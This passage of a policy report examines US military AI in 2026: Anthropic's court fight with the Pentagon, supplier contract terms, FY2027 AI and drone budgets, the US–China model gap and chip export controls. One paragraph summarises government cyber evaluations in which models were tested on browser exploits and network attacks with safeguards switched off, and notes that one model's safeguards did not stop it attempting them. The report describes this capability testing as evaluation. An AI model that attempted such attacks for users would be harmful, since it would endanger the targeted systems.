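On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases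 since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

### Contractors told to stop, then to wait

In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and said the outcome of the lawsuits might change the instructions again. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the order to remove Anthropic absolute.

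The September ruling gave contractors more reason to be cautious. Law360 reports in *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might do so even for work the Pentagon has no right to control, because maintaining two sets of software is inconvenient and losing a defence contract would be much worse. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

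Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The exception for the NSA suggests that the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's terms, and that it could accept them when it badly wanted the model. The NSA's work is among the most sensitive in the government, and an agency that feared sabotage would be unlikely to start there. The Pentagon could argue, however, that a supervised experiment is safer than building Claude into systems that commanders depend on in combat.

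### What the other companies accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply classified networks. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, according to press reports in February. None of the large suppliers' classified contracts is fully public, but OpenAI published part of its contract and The Information reported some of Google's terms in April.

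| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final offer | Most lawful uses | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for them without appropriate human oversight |
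| xAI | All lawful uses | No known exception | No known exception |

In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with a longer list of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, again for "lawful operational use".

OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's, but they depend on what Pentagon policy requires. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment but allows autonomous weapons, so a promise to follow it may rule out little. OpenAI replied to such criticism by saying that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, which would at least stop the Pentagon from loosening the limits later. Google's contract reportedly gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival that was replacing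 Anthropic.

OpenAI kept some practical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and help from its security-cleared staff. A model that runs only in a data centre can't easily steer a drone that has lost its connection. OpenAI may therefore be better placed than Anthropic was to notice misuse, and also to interfere with the Pentagon's work. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which treated possible interference by Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

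### Caution from Special Operations Command

Some military leaders were also more cautious than Hegseth. At a conference in Tampa in May, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops had to be "very careful" about how they used AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but people would need to be confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

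His colleagues said milder things:

- Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the command's top enlisted leader, saw AI handling administrative work so that operators had more time for their missions.
- Melissa Johnson, its head of acquisition, said AI should take over mundane tasks and was there to enhance operators' judgment, "not to replace" it.
- Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that AI "bots" had converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds during the Iran war, so that drone operators could use it.

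Only Bradley's comment was really a warning. Conley was describing a success, but his reported remarks included no error rate for those bots, and a mistake by them could expose a secret source. An anonymous Pentagon official, asked about Bradley, said the department wanted tools that helped troops find and strike targets faster.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the public often underestimates how cautious the military is. Commanders want to avoid hitting civilians and their own side, if only because they want their missions to succeed. They therefore have good reason to resist an unreliable weapon, but much less reason to resist a reliable surveillance system.

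### Companies, the executive or Congress

The best reason to let companies set limits is that they know their models. If Anthropic says Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, a general should want to hear it. But nobody elected Amodei, and companies can set foolish limits. A company's limits are also easy to escape when its rivals will sell without them. When Anthropic kept to its principles, the Pentagon got its AI from other companies.

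Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case for the executive. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. His reasons are that the president is elected, commanders are accountable for what they do, and only the government can see all the relevant secrets. This is persuasive about a particular battle, but as a general rule it lets the military set its own limits, with its own lawyers deciding what is lawful, often in private. Hegseth, for example, changed the meaning of "responsible AI" in a single speech.

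Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and stay in force when the defence secretary changes. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and require human authorisation before autonomous weapons kill. It had not become law by early December. Congress is slow, and a badly drafted ban could also prohibit the defensive guns that already protect ships.

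Still, Congress seems the best place to set the two limits Anthropic wanted, especially the one on surveillance, which concerns the rights of Americans at home. Anthropic complained that the law had fallen behind the technology, and the Pentagon answered that it would obey the law. A new statute would address Anthropic's complaint, and the Pentagon would have no grounds to object that a company was making the rules.

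### The Geneva talks

No act of Congress can bind China or Russia, which is the main argument for a treaty. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

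The Trump administration is open to some understandings on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. A non-binding text might attract countries that would never sign a treaty, and it could settle what "human judgment" means. But five years is a long time when the Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding text when the experts finish in 2028.

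## How does rivalry with China shape military AI spending?

Rivalry with China explains the Pentagon's spending on AI computing centres much better than its spending on drones. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $54 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Officials defend the computing centres as a way to win an "AI arms race", and the drones mainly by pointing to recent wars. About three-quarters of the combined $112.5 billion depends on a one-time bill that Congress had not passed by mid-November 2026.

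### Requested, authorised, appropriated and spent

A headline about "$54 billion for drones" usually refers to a budget request. The NDAA can authorise that spending but not fund it. Even after Congress appropriates the money, the Pentagon has to commit it by signing contracts (known as "obligating" it), and the cash may not leave the Treasury for years.

| Stage | Who acts | Where fiscal 2027 stood in early December 2026 |
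|---|---|---|
| Requested | The president | $1,450 billion for the Pentagon |
| Authorised | Congress, in the NDAA | A compromise bill, not yet law |
| Appropriated | Congress, in spending bills | A stopgap until 11 December |
| Spent | The Pentagon | Limited by the stopgap |

*Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the stopgap froze spending levels, a problem for anything that first appears in the 2027 request.

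The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) splits the request into $1.1 trillion of regular funding and $350 billion of mandatory funding. The $350 billion would come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) argues that using reconciliation stops Democrats from demanding more non-defence spending in return.

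Congress used the same procedure in 2025 to give the Pentagon about $153 billion. Almost a year later, only half of the money from that law was under contract or otherwise obligated, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Another such bill would therefore not guarantee quick results.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) breaks down most of the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks:

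- $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, the planned network of secure computing centres
- $6.8 billion to put AI into existing equipment, software and office work
- $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data between commands
- $2.2 billion for AI research

Computing takes almost four-fifths of the total. Maven has to share about 4% with another system.

The size of this increase is hard to determine because the Pentagon calls the AI request "historic" but gives no 2026 figure alongside it. In June 2025, officials put the fiscal 2026 request for autonomous systems at $13.4 billion, most of it for aircraft. ExecutiveGov reports that the 2027 request for drones and defences against them, more than $74 billion, would triple the 2026 level, which implies about $25 billion for 2026. The $13.4 billion and $74 billion figures cover different things, so they can't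 be used together to calculate a growth rate.

The AI computing centres had no funding in 2025 or 2026. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to find and buy autonomous systems, started with about $225 million. The 2027 request for the group is $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

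### Why the totals disagree

Four large numbers for drones are in circulation, and all of them can be correct.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | The one-time "Drone Dominance" request, including $14.4 billion for defences against drones |
| $54.0 billion | Drones and other autonomous systems across the whole budget, without those defences |
| $54.6 billion | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, meaning the one-time request plus about $1 billion of regular money |
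| Over $74 billion | All of the drones and all of the defences |

The Pentagon also uses the figure $20.6 billion in two ways. In one chapter of the overview, it is the total for defences against drones, including the $14.4 billion in the first row of the table. In a later chapter, and in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it covers drone programmes other than Drone Dominance. Adding the first version to $53.6 billion would count $14.4 billion twice and leave out a similar amount of other drone spending. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total is still about $74 billion.

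The $46 billion for AI computing is hard to trace because the Pentagon has spread it across several accounts. The news site Defence Blog found only $4.2 billion of it, less than 10%, in the tables that list equipment purchases. The rest must be in other accounts, such as research and operations.

Searching by name doesn't always help either. The Cipher Brief calls the drone organisation the "Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group", and Senate appropriators call it the "Defense Autonomous Working Group". AI is also part of programmes with other purposes. For example, the Pentagon wants more computing power for biodefence, partly to use AI there.

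Most of the money labelled autonomy pays for drones and what is needed to use or stop them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion for buying drones, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software and testing that would let the drones work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training. Software and testing, the part that most resembles AI, makes up about 8% of the total.

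### AI's share of the budget

A narrow count of AI covers software, data and computing. The closest official figure is $58.5 billion, or 4.0% of the Pentagon's total request of $1,450 billion. A broad count adds $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, for a total of $112.5 billion, or 7.8% of the request.

The shares are much smaller without the one-time bill. Excluding its $46.0 billion for computing reduces the narrow count to $12.5 billion. Excluding both that money and the bill's $39.2 billion for drones reduces the broad count to $27.3 billion.

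| Count | Whole request | Share of $1,450 billion | Regular budget only | Share of $1,100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: software, data and computing | $58.5 billion | 4.0% | $12.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Broad: adds all autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% | $27.3 billion | 2.5% |

Both counts probably overstate AI spending. The narrow one includes command networks that would exist without AI, and the broad one includes aircraft that people fly remotely from the ground. But both omit AI software that the Pentagon buys as part of a fighter or a missile.

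The $46 billion for computing is also meant to last several years. If the Pentagon spent it evenly over five years, the narrow count would be about $21.7 billion a year, or 1.5% of a budget this size. The 4% figure would therefore overstate AI's share of the defence budget in a typical year, even if Congress approved everything.

### What Congress has offered so far

About 76% of the AI funding in the broad count depends on the one-time bill, compared with 24% of the Pentagon's whole request, so AI stands to lose a much larger share of its funding if the bill fails. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June. Congress had still not finished the bill in late October, according to Daniels (2026) in *FY 2027 Defense Funding*.

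The regular spending bills are large, but they don't fill the gap. *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026) reported the House version in June. The Senate version followed in November. It moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

The committee put most of that money toward munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield for the United States ($9.4 billion), and the F-35 fighter ($5.7 billion). That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, so the transfer could cover only a fraction of the $46 billion for AI computing. The bill gives the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group an extra $3 billion, which is far more than it had in 2026 but only about 6% of the one-time request.

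The committee has a Republican majority, and it objects mostly to the method. It wants "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" because companies won't build factories for a customer whose funding may end after a year. This argument is strong for missiles and probably stronger for computing centres, because the Pentagon could build a centre with one-time money but would have to pay for electricity and staff every year, and new chips every few years.

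The Pentagon could reply that one-time money is more flexible. PureSource News reports that the drone group would have up to five years to obligate its share, which would let it wait for a better drone instead of rushing to buy one by year's end. But half the 2025 money was still unobligated after nearly a year, so the Senate committee has some reason to worry about delay.

In *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget*, McDougall (2026) found that lawmakers supported the administration's ambitions in some areas but resisted its plans for how to spend the money. The Senate's treatment of drones seems to fit that description.

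### The reasons officials give

Officials' stated reasons for the spending are only partial evidence of what caused it, since they choose reasons they think will persuade Congress. Those reasons still show which arguments the Pentagon expects to work.

| Item | 2027 request | Main reasons given | Part that China plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Lessons of recent conflicts | Main target of the programme it replaced |
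| Autonomous Warfare Command | Unclear | Importance of drones in future wars | Not named |
| AI computing | $46.0 billion | An "AI arms race", and waste from scattered chips | Implied |
| Golden Dome | $17.9 billion | Missile threats to the United States | Implied |

None of these reasons is AGI.

#### Drones and the Beijing parade

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, told reporters in April that "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The written request cites lessons from "recent conflicts" and singles out small attack drones. It doesn't name the conflicts, but Ukraine is the obvious one. The war with Iran was also almost two months old when the Pentagon published the request, and it has shown how expensive it can be to shoot down cheap drones.

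The drone group absorbed Replicator, a project the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap drones. Replicator had stalled by 2025, amid complaints from Congress about its lack of progress.

China showed new military drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Press reports say they alarmed the Pentagon, which created the new group within a few months. The parade may have made officials more willing to ask for a huge sum, but it can't have started the effort, because Trump had signed an order on "drone dominance" that June and Replicator was already two years old. A parade is also weak evidence of what a weapon can do, since the drones only have to look impressive.

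The $13.5 billion for logistics may be a better sign of China's influence. The Pentagon wants leased sites, thousands of modular containers and commercial transport so that it can keep drones supplied without using military ships and aircraft. In a war with China, the United States would have to get its drones across the Pacific, whereas Ukraine can drive its drones to the front. The spending therefore makes most sense as preparation for such a war, although the request doesn't describe it that way.

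The spending on defences against drones is less clearly tied to rivalry with China. The request for them rises from $3.9 billion to $20.6 billion, and the Pentagon lists them under defending the homeland. They would help protect more than 250 sites. A small drone over an American air base would be a problem whether it came from China, Iran or a hobbyist.

#### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. It would be a sub-unified command, which sits below a larger combatant command. The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees the plan as a sign of how central drones will be in future conflicts. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the target in a 30 November memo is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

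That date is the first day of fiscal 2028, so most of the command's running costs should appear in the next budget. The $4.3 billion for people and training in the 2027 request could help prepare its staff. But if Congress provides only a few billion dollars for drones, Hegseth's new headquarters may be ready well before the drones it is meant to command.

#### Computing centres

The Pentagon invokes rivalry most explicitly when it argues for spending on computing. It says it needs the AI Arsenal "to win the AI arms race" and to secure a permanent advantage. It doesn't name its rival in that passage, but China is the only plausible candidate because it has the strongest AI companies outside the United States.

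Officials also say the centres would save money. Parts of the Pentagon now buy their own clusters of AI chips as they need them, which the request calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Sharing would mean fewer idle chips and better prices. This is plausible, but the request doesn't estimate the savings, which would have to be large to justify spending $46 billion.

The two arguments would lead to different decisions if money were short. Officials who mainly wanted to save money would start with a small shared centre and measure its use, while those who mainly wanted to beat China would build as much as possible straight away. The size of the request suggests that beating China matters more than saving money.

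#### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is mostly satellites, radars and interceptors, so neither count of AI spending above includes it. AI could still help its command system sort real warheads from decoys. The Pentagon says Golden Dome is meant to defend against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which covers China and Russia as well as North Korea.

Almost all of the $17.9 billion is one-time money. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Senate committee thinks relying on it "threatens" the programme's success. The $9.4 billion in the Senate bill is a cut, but it may help the programme more than a $17.5 billion request that Congress doesn't fund.

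### Would the Pentagon spend this much without China?

Trump proposed the size of the 2027 military budget before officials divided it among programmes. On 7 January 2026 he announced that it should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. He cited "very troubled and dangerous times" and did not name a country in that sentence. The war with Iran began seven weeks later, so it can't explain the total, though it may have affected how officials divided it. With more than $400 billion extra to allocate, almost every programme, including AI, had a good chance of growing.

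China is prominent in the Pentagon's strategy, but the budget overview puts defending the homeland ahead of deterring China. Its section on deterring China lists $11.7 billion for forces and bases in the Pacific and $2 billion to support Taiwan, together 0.9% of the request. The main AI items are in a separate chapter on rebuilding the military.

That 0.9% is far too low an estimate of what the United States spends because of China. The Pentagon leaves out anything it could easily move to another region, which excludes nearly all software and most ships, even a submarine used only to monitor the Chinese navy.

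Rivalry with China probably accounts for more of the Pentagon's computing request than of its drone request. Without that rivalry, the Pentagon would still have seen what cheap drones did in Ukraine, and Iran would still be firing them at American forces. The Pentagon would probably still buy large numbers of drones, but it would have less need for a supply network that could span an ocean. The $46 billion for computing would be much harder to justify, because neither Russia nor Iran has an AI industry that could plausibly overtake America's.

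The Senate Appropriations Committee doesn't single out China either. It justifies its bill by the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", which it lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China comes first on that list, but most of the money the committee moved into the regular budget is for munitions, and the committee notes that operations in 2026 showed how small American stocks were.

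The White House's technology strategy came out in August 2026, four months after the Pentagon published these requests, so it cannot explain any of them. Tucker (2026), in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*, credits the strategy with important measures to encourage innovation and considers what it means for deterring China. The strategy could influence the fiscal 2028 request, due in February. Until then, it is better evidence of what the White House wants to emphasise than of what the military is buying.

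### Has the money followed the rhetoric?

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and says the United States must win the competition for technological supremacy. But only about 1.1% of the Pentagon's regular budget request, which excludes one-time money, is for AI. The same request includes roughly $80 billion for ships and other sea power, more than six times as much.

Some of the money most relevant to a technological race with China is actually falling:

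- Funding for science and technology drops 8%, from $27.8 billion to $25.7 billion.
- Applied research, which turns scientific ideas into possible military uses, drops from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion.
- The main shipbuilding table shows the Navy buying three small or medium uncrewed vessels, down from 17, with funding falling from $3.1 billion to $0.4 billion.

The cut to uncrewed vessels is particularly surprising, since a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea.

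The Pentagon explains its research budget by saying that it received $6.2 billion of one-time research money in 2026, which let it start some projects early, and that it moved $1.5 billion away from research that was performing badly or had no specific military purpose. The Drone Dominance money may similarly explain the budget for vessels, because it would buy drones for use on and under the water as well as in the air. The Navy could then end up with more vessels, but only if Congress passes the one-time bill.

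AI software is cheap for the Pentagon because companies have already paid to develop the frontier models, and it only has to buy access. GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users on far less than the budget of a warship. A small share of spending can therefore accompany a large change in how people work, so cost alone is a poor guide to whether AI or ships matter more.

However, that reply doesn't work for computing, which is expensive and, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, in short supply. The administration has put nearly all of its proposed funding for this shortage in the bill least likely to pass. Its budget requests match the rhetoric, but Congress has not yet appropriated money to match, and the Senate's November bill suggests that it will fund only part of what the administration requested.

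### AGI in the budget

The AI sections of the 2027 request cover present-day technology, namely commercial chatbots, Maven, data, computing and drones. They contain no argument for spending based on AGI or superintelligence. The Pentagon published them in April, five months before Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", so they call the technology AI.

A few items could support work on more advanced systems. The computing plan includes a "strategic training core", where the Pentagon could presumably train large models of its own, and the $2.2 billion for research covers "leading-edge" techniques. But the same facilities could also train a model to recognise ships in satellite photographs. The request includes no target for general ability and no laboratory to pursue one.

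Another $500 million would go to Hegseth's pace-setting projects. Its listed uses are automating work in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. These are sensible uses of AI in 2027, and much more modest than the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024.

The least transparent item is $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", which is supposed to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The details are classified, so it could include research on AGI, though it could just as easily pay for cyber weapons or better targeting. Even if all of it went to AGI, it would be less than 0.2% of the Pentagon's request.

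## How far ahead is the United States, and is China pursuing AGI?

The United States is roughly three to eight months ahead of China in its best AI models, and probably years ahead in making the chips that run them. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in factory robots. The two armed forces are harder to compare because the Pentagon has used AI in a war, while most of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from articles, contracts and parades. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. The Chinese government has mentioned AGI too, but its targets are about getting people to use existing AI.

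### Measuring a lead in months

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that US officials believe the United States leads China by about six months and that American experts put the lead at six months or less, with no method given for either estimate.

The usual way to measure the US lead is to score a Chinese model on a set of tests, then find when an American model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 was already at 368. The estimate depends partly on when one measures, because the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that, as nobody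 released a better open model.

Others have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI has its own combined index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran a set of benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

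| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Combined index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 tests of narrow hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
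| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. American progress comes in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American releases. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that matching the Chinese model to the better of the two makes the gap look too short, while matching it to the worse makes it look too long. Fitting smooth curves to both countries' results avoids the problem. Raschka matched each Chinese model to the first American one that equalled or beat it, so his figures probably understate the gap.

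The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also has different coding and science tasks, which may explain part of the change. But developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so I trust the private tests more.

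Percentage estimates of the gap are even less useful, because they come from different tests and none of them shows how long China would take to catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index had already reported 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

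Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how much one test can mislead. It beat the leading American models at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the model's release. Within a week, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

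However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries. The Chinese model may therefore be more useful than the American ones to a criminal without special access.

A six-month lead also matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, a country six months behind has models that handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's do. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, its models would handle tasks more than half as long.

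### Models anyone can download

The United States trails China in open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, scored 323 on Raschka's measure, which put it 177 days behind the frontier and almost three months behind Kimi. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company falls behind, another can take its place, as Moonshot did after DeepSeek.

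This lead is commercially useful because companies and governments abroad can run Chinese models on their own computers and adapt them. Its military value is less clear, since the Pentagon's suppliers can download the same files. Oversight may be the bigger problem for Washington. The government reviews that officials described to AI companies in August exempted open models, including Chinese ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One executive said this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

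### Chips and computing

American experts think China is probably years behind in making advanced chips. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, so it struggles to make large numbers of chips that match Nvidia's. Nvidia sells millions of advanced AI chips a year, but Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

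Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. Their count covered only a small part of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the American lead is large enough that even quite big errors would not erase it.

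Funding figures also suggest that the United States is ahead. Stanford's index, as summarised by Caixin Global, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026) reports that Z.AI, one of China's leading developers, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which would not buy much computing power at American prices.

Counting the chips in each country understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they can also rent chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. Chinese companies can train models this way without importing chips.

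### Seven changes to the export controls

Since 2025 the United States has loosened its chip controls, reinterpreted them and then tightened them again. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces the rule on Chinese companies' foreign branches back to November 2023.

| Date | What the government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Required licences to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate | Tighter |
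| April 2025 | Stopped sales of one of the last AI chips Nvidia could still offer in China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce Biden's rule on chip sales worldwide | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed the Nvidia sales again, for a share of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider some better chips case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Told exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied | Clarified |
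| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The decision in May 2025 confused some American companies, which concluded that they could now sell to Chinese firms outside China. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, though the number is unclear. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to tell exporters that the older rule had remained in force.

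The January 2026 change was more deliberate. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include keeping the chips away from military users. The total computing power of the exported chips also can't exceed half that of the chips shipped to US customers, which is a high limit given that the Pentagon says it is racing China.

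On paper, the November rule closes the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre abroad needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a control on "super intelligence (SI) chips" and said the Treasury Department and National Security Council had directed and written it.

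Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the administration's approach "incoherent". The sequence supports his view and makes it very difficult to tell whether controls work. A narrow gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. But the controls might push Chinese companies to buy chips on the black market or develop better ones at home. Chinese companies already take a leaner approach than American ones, according to Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts, though their models may perform somewhat worse as a result.

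Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. His statement is some of the better evidence that export controls matter.

### Learning from American answers

Chinese developers also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models, but the dispute is over using a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, though it can also see the account records.

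If copying contributes much to Chinese progress, the gap in months is a poor guide to how fast China could advance alone. A company that trains its models on the leader's answers, a method called distillation, can follow closely and still struggle to overtake. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weak hacking results. This is plausible because American models tend to refuse requests to write cyberattacks, which leaves few good answers to copy.

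American companies have become better at blocking the practice. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of the new safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times, and the chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

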